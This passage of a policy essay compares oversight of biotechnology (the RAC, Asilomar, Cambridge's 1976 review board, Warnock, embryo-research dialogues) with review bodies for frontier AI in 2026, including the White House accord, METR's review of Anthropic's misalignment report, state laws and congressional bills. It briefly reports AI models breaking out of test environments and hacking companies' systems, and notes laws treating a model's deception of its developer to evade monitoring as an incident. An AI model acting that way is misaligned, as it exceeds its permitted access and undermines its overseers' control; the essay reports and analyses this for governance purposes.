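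The staff had a political interest in embarrassing NIH, but the department's admission that approval had been given does not depend on their good faith. The approval itself does not show that the 2015 reviewers were captured, because no independent panel has said whether it would have refused the experiment. The later denials are more damaging. They may have begun as a careless answer that nobody checked, but an outside overseer would have had less reason to defend that answer for so long.

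*Monkeypox* (Moffit and Howell, 2024), a hostile opinion piece, explains that the staff wanted final approval of such research to move from NIH to an independent body. Whether it should move is still an open question. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Letter to Director Bhattacharya* (2026) asks about two NIH scientists whom federal prosecutors have charged with conspiring to smuggle biological materials and lying to investigators. The charges are against individuals and are not findings about NIH's reviews, but they have given Congress another reason to ask how well the agency oversees its own laboratories.

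An independent body could still be captured, and it might be easier for politicians to control. A president who dislikes a line of research could fill a small board with people who agree with him. The 2025 order that halted gain-of-function funding shows how quickly a White House can change the rules in either direction.

### What made capture harder

Public records did the most good. Wright (2016) suggests in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that genetic engineering may be the best documented technology ever to come out of a laboratory, thanks to photocopiers and American laws on open government. She could criticise the RAC in such detail because it met in public and kept minutes. A 1972 law requires most federal advisory committees to do both, but exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. The 2017 review group was exempt for this reason, and after five years GAO's auditors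 still could not establish whether its members had the right expertise.

Outsiders also need a way to make a committee reconsider. The biologists who protested in 1975 got a stricter draft because the RAC still needed their cooperation, and Rifkin got an environmental assessment because he could go to court. Adding a few lay members did less by itself. Califano's appointees asked different questions, but they relied on evidence that scientists had gathered for their own purposes, and nobody on the committee stopped the potato test.

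People who want to fund an experiment should not decide whether it gets reviewed. The 2017 framework made this mistake by letting NIAID decide which proposals to refer. A simple improvement would have been to let the review group call in any proposal, or check a random sample of those NIAID had decided not to refer. The 2026 policy's audits are a step in this direction. Everyone running similar experiments should also have to report harm directly to the reviewers, with penalties for failing to do so. For years the RAC asked for reports of adverse events, but it received most of them only after Gelsinger had died.

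## Public deliberation: who sets the question

People who join a review late usually have to answer a question that someone else has chosen. The critics whom Joseph Califano appointed to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1978, for example, could vote on how strictly scientists should contain their bacteria. They had much less chance to discuss whether anyone should use recombinant DNA to alter people or make weapons, because the committee's job was containment.

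Public deliberation can bring them in earlier. It is an informed discussion, mostly among people who don't do the research, whose results feed into a decision. Participants learn about the subject, hear from people who disagree, and talk it over. A poll, by contrast, collects the opinions people already have, and few people have any about embryology. A consultation invites comments from whoever cares enough to send them, which favours organised campaigns. Publicity explains or promotes a decision already made.

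Some exercises mix these, so it helps to ask who framed the question, who took part, and whether anyone had to act on the result.

### The Warnock Committee

The British government set up Mary Warnock's committee in July 1982, four years after the birth of the first IVF baby. Its terms of reference, reprinted in Hansard (1984), covered developments in human fertilisation and embryology, their "social, ethical and legal implications", and the policies they called for. In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock called these terms very precise and in some ways restricted, though they did explicitly include ethics.

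Ministers appointed 16 members to the committee, including doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Only one, Anne McLaren, was an embryologist. The committee heard from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. It never published this evidence or explained how the evidence affected its recommendations, so nobody can tell whether the public's letters changed them.

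The committee's most important move was to ask up to what stage of development scientists could justifiably destroy an embryo, instead of when a person's life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* explains that the committee declined to say when life begins for a person because any answer would mix facts with moral judgements. People with different views of the embryo could negotiate over the stage. But anyone who thought scientists should never destroy embryos had lost much of the argument once the committee started looking for a stage.

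Three members did think so, and dissented from allowing any embryo research. Four others would have allowed research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but not the creation of embryos for research, so the committee supported creating them by only 9 votes to 7. In a separate dissent, two members objected to the committee's strict position on surrogacy. The report printed all three dissents, so Parliament could see how divided the committee was.

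Opponents of embryo research used the report too. In November 1984 an MP presented a petition from more than 250 people in and around Margate (Hansard, 1984). The petitioners welcomed the committee's statement that the embryo's status was a matter of fundamental principle that belonged in legislation.

The committee's advice was not binding. Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985, much as the committee had recommended, but did not legislate on IVF and embryo research until 1990. The government's bill included two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and one allowing it for up to 14 days. In April 1990, after years of debate, MPs voted 364 to 193 in a free vote to allow the research.

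### A city stops Harvard

Cambridge, Massachusetts, moved much faster. In 1976 Harvard planned to convert a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest level of physical containment. Some Harvard biologists objected, as did the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who warned that something like a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. Vellucci loathed Harvard, according to Cambridge Day (2026). The city held its first hearing on 23 June, the day NIH issued its Guidelines. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the hearing opened with high-school students singing "This Land is Your Land".

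In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended the halt by three months. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, since the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He instead named eight residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun from a local hospital's board, a public health nurse and two doctors. None of the eight did biological research.

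The board's question was whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It left out weapons, human genetic engineering and profit. But laypeople would judge the evidence, and the city had the power to act on their answer. The board could hire consultants, request laboratory plans and ask for reports from the biosafety committees at Harvard and MIT.

Its members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury. In December they recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions. Dalton found in *DNA, Eventually* that the board had impressed both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a colleague who supported it. Wald's praise is good evidence that the process was fair, since his side lost. Meselson's one reservation was that the board wanted specially weakened bacteria in every P3 experiment, a precaution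 he thought sufficient for P4 work. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who presented the report, answered that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3. NIH began lowering its requirements within two years.

Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that on 7 February 1977 Vellucci proposed a total ban, lost, and then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to every laboratory in the city, including private ones, which NIH's rules did not cover. Laboratories had to train their staff, check whether engineered bacteria were surviving in workers' guts, and report unusual illnesses. A new city committee would review every project and had to approve any experiment for which NIH later relaxed containment, so NIH's changes did not apply automatically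 in Cambridge. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

The halt constrained research only modestly. A final 30-day extension affected MIT, which had some P3 laboratories ready, but not Harvard, whose laboratories would not be finished until May or June. The ordinance lasted much longer. Barbara Ackermann, a councillor, had predicted that if the city banned the research, scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb. The city regulated the research instead, and the industry came to the city.

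In 1980 the council revived the review board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Biogen, a genetic engineering company, opened in the city in 1983, and about 130 biotech companies now hold permits there, so the rules clearly did not drive companies away. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks local oversight helped attract them, but he runs that system, and companies had an obvious reason to settle near Harvard and MIT.

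### Mitochondrial donation

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 let British ministers legalise mitochondrial donation by regulation, but the technique took about ten years to reach patients. Expert panels convened by the fertility regulator, the HFEA, reviewed its safety in 2011, 2013 and 2014. They found no evidence that it was unsafe, but asked for more experiments. In 2012 the Nuffield Council concluded that it would be ethical for families to use the technique if it proved safe and effective enough.

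That year the HFEA also ran a public dialogue in which small groups learned about the technique and discussed it in workshops, about 1,000 people answered a survey, and anyone could fill in an open questionnaire. The workshop and survey responses were mostly favourable, while most people who filled in the questionnaire were opposed. The HFEA told ministers that there was broad support. This was probably a fair reading, because open questionnaires attract campaigners, but a sponsor that wanted the opposite answer could have relied on the questionnaire.

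Ministers also chose the vocabulary. In 2014 the health department adopted a working definition of genetic modification that covered only nuclear DNA, which let it say that mitochondrial donation was not genetic modification, although a girl born this way could pass the donor's mitochondrial genes to her own children. Robert Winston, a fertility specialist who supported the technique, objected that it obviously was genetic modification and that saying so would have built more public trust.

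In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The HFEA waited for another scientific review before it allowed treatment, and it has decided on each patient separately. By July 2025 it had approved 35 patients. That month, doctors in Newcastle reported that seven of the women they had treated had given birth to eight children. The level of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the children's blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, which is below the level that usually causes disease.

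### Seventy people and the 14-day rule

In 2023 the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a consortium of laboratories that study early development, asked the public about the 14-day rule. It commissioned a dialogue and shared the cost with Sciencewise, a publicly funded engagement programme. *Public dialogue on research involving early human embryos* (2023), by Hopkins Van Mil, the company that ran the dialogue, describes the aim as finding the conditions under which embryo research could be "used to its fullest" within the public's hopes and concerns. Participants could still oppose the research, and some did, but the stated aim presupposed that it should continue.

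The company paid 70 people to take part, most for about 15 hours. It recruited people with a range of views. At the start, 38 supported research on embryos up to 14 days, 15 opposed it and 17 were neutral. Only 18 had heard of the 14-day rule. The participants questioned scientists, regulators, ethicists and people who had been through fertility treatment or repeated miscarriages.

Many participants came to support some extension, provided that regulation stayed strict and scientists treated embryos with respect. Some wanted to add three or four days and then review the results. Others, especially in the group that met in Newcastle, favoured 28 days, some of them partly because they believed researchers preferred it. A few wanted no change, and a few wanted to abolish the limit or extend it considerably. The organisers did not offer a fixed set of options or count votes, so the findings describe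 participants' opinions but do not establish a majority for any particular limit.

Accounts of the dialogue generalised its finding to the public as a whole. The press release, *Public support for extending the 14-day rule on human embryo research* (2023), mentioned the 70 participants only below its headline. BBC Science Focus reported that the public had backed the proposals. The Progress Educational Trust (PET), a fertility and genetics charity, later cited the dialogue alongside two opinion polls as evidence that the British public was open to an extension. Robin Lovell-Badge, who co-chaired the consortium's oversight group, was more careful, telling BBC Science Focus that there was no mandate for change yet, only "a strong pointer".

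The participants' most serious worry was eugenics. Hopkins Van Mil recommended discussing genetic testing separately from the 14-day rule. That makes sense legally, because the rule doesn't govern testing, but it would also remove the subject that troubled participants most from the next discussion of the rule.

### A larger dialogue

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' dialogue was larger and gave people more time. According to the Council's *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026), 135 people had taken part in local conversations by February. They had relevant experience or came from groups that medical research tends to neglect. A separate citizens' summit then brought together about 110 people, chosen to reflect the British population, for 25 hours over six sessions.

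The organisers presented three possible policies through nine fictional conversations. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* page includes one between a father and daughter who disagree about their Christian faith and embryo research, and another about the causes of repeated miscarriage. Such stories make an abstract rule easier to discuss, but whoever writes them decides which losses and hopes feel most vivid.

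An oversight group advised on the dialogue. The minutes of its April meeting, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026), list a historian as chair, as well as ethicists, a sociologist, a consultant on faith and several reproductive scientists. One of these scientists is Peter Rugg-Gunn, the scientific lead of the consortium that commissioned the 2023 dialogue. His presence is a reason for caution, but the group asked good questions. It asked whether participants had changed their minds and why, and advised including the views of people who wanted a lower limit or no limit.

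Ipsos, the polling company that helped run the dialogue, told the group that similar values were emerging from the local conversations and the summit. The council later recommended a 30-day limit. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher who supports the extension, argued in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions that 110 people is a normal size for such an exercise. She is right, and that many people is enough to find out what considerations matter to the public, but not to measure national opinion precisely.

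| Exercise | Who set the question | Who took part | Binding decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976 | The city manager | Eight residents | A city ordinance within two months of the report |
| Warnock, 1982 to 1984 | Ministers | 16 appointees | An Act on surrogacy after one year, and one on IVF and embryo research after six |
| Mitochondrial donation, 2012 | The HFEA, at ministers' request | Workshop groups, a survey sample and anyone who wrote in | Regulations in 2015 |
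| 14-day rule, 2023 | Embryo researchers and Sciencewise | 70 paid recruits | None |
| 14-day rule, 2025 to 2026 | The Nuffield Council | 135 people locally and about 110 at a summit | None so far |

None of these exercises was binding on its own. Cambridge reached a decision fastest, probably because the experiments were on hold until the council acted, so the scientists needed an answer as much as their critics did.

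### Do dialogues manufacture consent?

The sponsor of a dialogue usually picks the question, the speakers and the company that writes the summary. Participants in the 2023 dialogue found the science "mind-blowing", and Hopkins Van Mil reports that they quickly came to admire the people doing it. Two weeks of meeting likeable experts probably affected their opinions. Anna Smajdor complains that the promises of benefit come from scientists, and her complaint applies here too. Lay participants can judge whether preventing miscarriages would justify a longer limit, but they can't easily assess whether extending it would have that effect.

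Discussion does not always produce consent, though. In 2003 the British government funded *GM Nation?*, a national debate on genetically modified crops run by an independent board. Most people who went to its open meetings were hostile to the crops, as one might expect of volunteers. But the organisers also recruited small groups from the general public, and their members became more worried as they learned more. The next year, ministers approved one type of maize in principle, with conditions, but its developer soon abandoned it.

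The independent board may explain some of the difference, but the subject probably explains more. Shoppers had little to gain from the crops, whereas many families have experienced infertility or miscarriage. The embryo dialogues are therefore decent evidence that many people would accept a longer limit if it brought the promised benefits, but poor evidence that it would bring them. Sponsors could make such dialogues more convincing by letting opponents help choose the question and the speakers, and by publishing participants' views from before and after the discussions.

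### What Asilomar left out

The 1975 Asilomar meeting had no lay panel. David Baltimore told the participants at the start that they would leave aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Ben Hurlbut argues that the Asilomar model gets democracy wrong, because those who stand to profit from a technology shouldn't be the only ones to decide what it is for. Blue and Hogan (2024) take up his argument in *Getting democracy wrong* and add that the public ends up reacting to technologies whose direction experts have already set.

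Paul Berg replied that the meeting succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. He had a point, since the participants had four days and struggled to agree even on containment. Leaving out weapons did omit a real danger, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make them, but a resolution passed in California was unlikely to have stopped it.

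Berg's reply is a better argument for limiting the agenda than for limiting who took part. The Cambridge board considered an equally narrow question with no research biologists among its members and still reached a verdict that both sides respected. The Warnock Committee took on the ethics as well and finished in two years, though with three dissents. Asilomar's organisers could reasonably have dealt with containment first if someone else had then taken up the other questions, but for years nobody with much authority did.

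Blue and Hogan extend the criticism to AI. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar that produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan object that prominent critics of the industry were absent and that many attendees had a financial interest in AI. They quote Berg's own warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for his approach.

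They also argue that the principles drew attention to speculative future dangers and away from harms such as discrimination and surveillance. That argument is less convincing now that AI models have broken into real companies' systems during tests, but their objection to the process doesn't depend on it. If the dangers are as great as the institute believes, the public has an even stronger claim to help decide what risks to accept.

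### Public input on AI

Developers have since asked the public for advice, mostly about how a chatbot should behave. In the clearest case of such advice having an effect, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in many countries to rank alternative answers to difficult requests. In August 2025 it published a comparison of their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Most of the preferences agreed with the document. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

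So public input changed OpenAI's rules, but the exercise was closer to a survey than to deliberation. Participants judged the answers individually and didn't have to persuade each other, and OpenAI chose both the requests and which disagreements to act on. Anthropic had run a similar exercise in 2023, when about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic used the results to train an experimental model, and in 2024 it added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

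Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab came closer to real deliberation in 2025. It worked with companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal to bring together members of the public in the United States and India to discuss how AI agents should act on people's behalf. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. The companies had not committed to following the results. Cambridge also held a town hall meeting on AI in 2025, but this time the city had not paused anyone's work.

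The best example of deliberation leading to law comes from Taiwan and concerns a narrower problem. In March 2024 the government invited a random sample of citizens to discuss online fraud, including advertisements that used AI to impersonate celebrities. About 450 took part in small online groups. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, a measure the participants had favoured. As in Cambridge, the government wanted an answer and could impose it on companies that had taken no part in the discussion.

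The question in these exercises was never whether a company should train a more capable model, use it internally or release it. Those decisions carry most of the risk that prior review would address. They are also harder to put to the public, because a developer may not want to reveal its plans and delays are expensive. A jury of residents could handle the technical material if it had four months, as the Cambridge board did. It would also need access to the company's evidence, and someone with the authority to keep the model on hold until the jury finished.

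## Review bodies for frontier AI: what exists and what is proposed

As of December 2026, no American statute requires developers to ask permission before releasing a frontier model. The federal government has nevertheless used a private request and a set of export controls to delay the general release of one model and force two others off the market. The public still doesn't know what standard the models had to meet.

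An AI review body is any body outside the development team that examines a frontier model, or a decision about one, whether or not it can stop the model or decision. Quite a few bodies now fit that definition. Most can only examine and advise, and several of those that can stop a model can do so only after its release.

### A voluntary review with secret terms

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026. In it, he asked developers to submit new models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion piece by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress. Under one clause, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

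Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass or what happens if it does badly. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. Even the health department's much-criticised 2017 review of pathogen research had published criteria.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disputes that the review is really voluntary. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. Americans presumably lost access too because export controls restrict what foreigners may receive,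 and an online service open to everyone can't easily keep foreigners out.

Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it offered a preview only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this bad news and said it had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

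The government delayed the release of GPT-5.6 by about 12 days. This is unusually good evidence of constraint because Altman said publicly what OpenAI would have done otherwise. Anthropic faced a much harsher constraint, but it came after release, and from export controls rather than the review. Neither case was a permanent refusal, since OpenAI launched its model and Anthropic has since released newer versions of the two models involved.

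Other accounts describe a much gentler system. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described American policy in late September as self-regulation, and quoted Trump praising the developers' "tremendous self-policing". The stricter and gentler accounts each fit part of the arrangement. The government leaves companies to manage safety day to day, but they know it may step in when they want to release something. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison of three bills in the newsletter Transformer, still said that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

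This evidence is incomplete, though, because both June episodes came before officials completed the framework, and little is public about how the review has worked since August. If a company quietly changed its plans after a phone call, the change would not appear in the public record.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the government having such power without rules. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court for months over a separate matter, so it was hard to be sure that the export controls were only about hacking. Without a published standard, a president could also clear one company's model and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. The worry is reasonable even if none of this has happened.

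### Whom the testers answer to

The government's specialist testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly called CAISI. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report by Garance Burke, raised doubts in November about how independent they are. According to her sources, CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

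CAISSI was never independent in the way a court is, because the Commerce Department answers to the president. But an informal reporting line leaves no record of what the White House asked for or what the testers told it. If the testers found a model dangerous, someone could tell them that its release mattered to the president, and neither Congress nor the public would hear of it. The AP report is about who the staff answer to and is not evidence that anyone has changed a test result.

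CAISSI also has to keep up with the companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposal under which the centre would evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the requirement would lapse at a deadline. It concludes that this check would constrain developers only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to evaluate every new frontier model. A 30-day voluntary review has much the same weakness, because overworked testers may not finish in time.

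### Six companies and a deadline

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign. The signatories promised to adopt internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, and to give the staff in charge enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. They also promised independent audits and a board-level committee at each company to review its progress.

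The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Although he was announcing outside audits, he told reporters that it was very hard to have somebody come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start.

It had no dates either until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which had adopted its charter only in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out what each company agreed to do.

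By 31 December it must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee on whether it is complying.

These are commitments to set up reviewers, with little detail about what the reviewers will do. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The new controls must also monitor "critical areas" that nobody has fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting.

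The auditors will be able to see whatever their contracts allow, and to advise. Nothing in the published commitments lets them impose conditions or stop a model. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, as drug companies do with commercial IRBs. An auditor who publishes a damning report could still embarrass a company into action, but the White House has not promised that the reports will be public.

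Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, sent the Senate a letter asking for much more than the accord offered. They called for binding standards written by the government and mandatory, independent audits. They welcomed the companies' voluntary steps towards openness, but objected that the companies decide how far those steps go.

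### Reviewers inside the company

Some of the strongest formal powers over a frontier model belong to company directors. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that preserved this power. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. The trust can influence decisions about a model indirectly, through the directors it chooses, but does not examine the model itself.

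A board committee's power over releases may not help with an accident during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The committee also depends on what managers tell it, so it can't act on warnings they don't pass on. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity for months before the break-in.

Outside evaluators, by contrast, are free to speak but usually see little. For years, developers mostly let them query an early version of a model through an interface. With that access, evaluators can find out whether the model can write malicious code when asked, but they learn almost nothing about how often the company's monitoring fails or what the model does during training.

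In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, which could let them read incident reports and talk to the engineers who wrote them. A pledge covers only the company that makes it, and that company can withdraw it. Senator Adam Schiff took up the general idea the same month in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted a law requiring every developer to have them.

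### What METR could and could not do

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, provides the best recent example of outside review. Anthropic had published a report concluding that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR published its assessment, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October.

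METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do that much harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

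This verdict is much less comforting than it first seems. If the models are safe because they are limited, then Anthropic, whose business is improving them, makes them less safe with every improvement.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access to private material therefore made the review better. METR was also free to state this judgement publicly, which counts against any suspicion that Anthropic had captured it.

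But METR could only publish its findings, whereas a reviewer with the power to attach conditions might have told Anthropic to fix its monitoring before training a more capable model. Anthropic announced its training delay about six weeks later, but nobody outside the company can tell whether METR's criticism contributed. A reviewer in METR's position also needs the company's goodwill to see the next set of private examples. METR doesn't seem to have softened its findings to keep that goodwill, though a less secure organisation might.

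### States and foreign governments

California has the first enforceable American rules for frontier AI, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. The law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

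A developer must publish a report with each new model it releases. It has 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also summarize for the office, normally every three months, its assessments of the risks from using models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can delay or block a model's release.

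An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by making developers liable for serious harm and creating a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee their work. Technology companies fought it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In a passage that the California State Assembly quotes in its analysis of SB 53, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. The experts he then commissioned recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 followed their advice.

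New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new state office. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a comparison by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, puts the maximum penalties under the state laws at between $1 million and $3 million. A fine of that size would matter little to a company that spends billions on chips, although the publicity might matter more.

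State law can still be broader than the federal alternatives. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the state laws count it as a critical incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. A federal draft from June left that out. But both state laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, so a developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less could fall outside both laws.

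The European Union has the strongest explicit powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers whose models could cause large-scale harm must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require changes. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

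Developers don't need the AI Office's approval before a release, so Europe can usually stop a model only after people have started using it. The Act also mainly concerns models on the European market, so an American company that uses a new model only in its own research in the United States is largely beyond the office's power.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers. It can advise them but cannot block a release. In China, companies have needed approval since August 2023 to offer generative AI to the public, which means passing a security assessment and registering with the authorities. This is genuine prior review, but much of it concerns politically unacceptable answers.

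### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three serious bills, and Hashim and colleagues think two of them are the strongest yet. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. It began as part of a 269-page discussion draft in June, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among his cosponsors. Under the July version, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), all developers would publish a report on each new model, and large developers would also tell the regulator about catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per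 day, far more than the state penalties.

The largest developers would also have to use an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess AI companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a sympathetic analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies would be in this group. In the version discussed in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the plan, the verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If they found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

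The July bill gave little detail about who would run this system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, criticises it for establishing the regulator in one line of the definitions section. That line has the commerce secretary appoint an under secretary for AI security, who would then have to write the rules for verifiers, license them and decide when to revoke a licence. After the reports about CAISSI, a regulator appointed by one cabinet member does not look very independent.

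Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The July bill had promised uniform national standards to avoid what Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) called a patchwork of state regulations. But the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

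Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December. The bill would create a full licensing system, under which no company could release an advanced model without approval. Independent verification organisations would do the testing and officials would make the decision, so the officials would need enough expertise to notice when a model had been badly tested.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and have since produced a discussion draft. Maloy is a Republican and the other two are Democrats, so the act is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably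 dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which should include hacking a company by mistake.

The same bill would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models become more capable, or the resources used to develop them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. No other existing or proposed body would have a similar power.

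*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs on models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A review that began at release would have missed those incidents, because they happened during testing. Of the three bills, hers deals most directly with incidents at that stage. MONITOR's approval comes before release, and the July version of FRONTIER mainly required the largest companies to report on internal risks.

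Funding is a less visible difference. A developer required to retain a private verifier would presumably pay for it, and the July version of FRONTIER relied on conflict-of-interest and funding-disclosure rules to keep verifiers honest. Government evaluators would not depend on fees from the companies, but Congress would have to fund enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from nothing.

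Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. FRONTIER's July version gave officials 180 days to write important rules. Even that is about twice the three months between OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 and the September accord.

None of this is close to becoming law. Trump still opposed federal legislation in September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it hasn't passed will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help, though they will need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

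### Anthropic writes a bill

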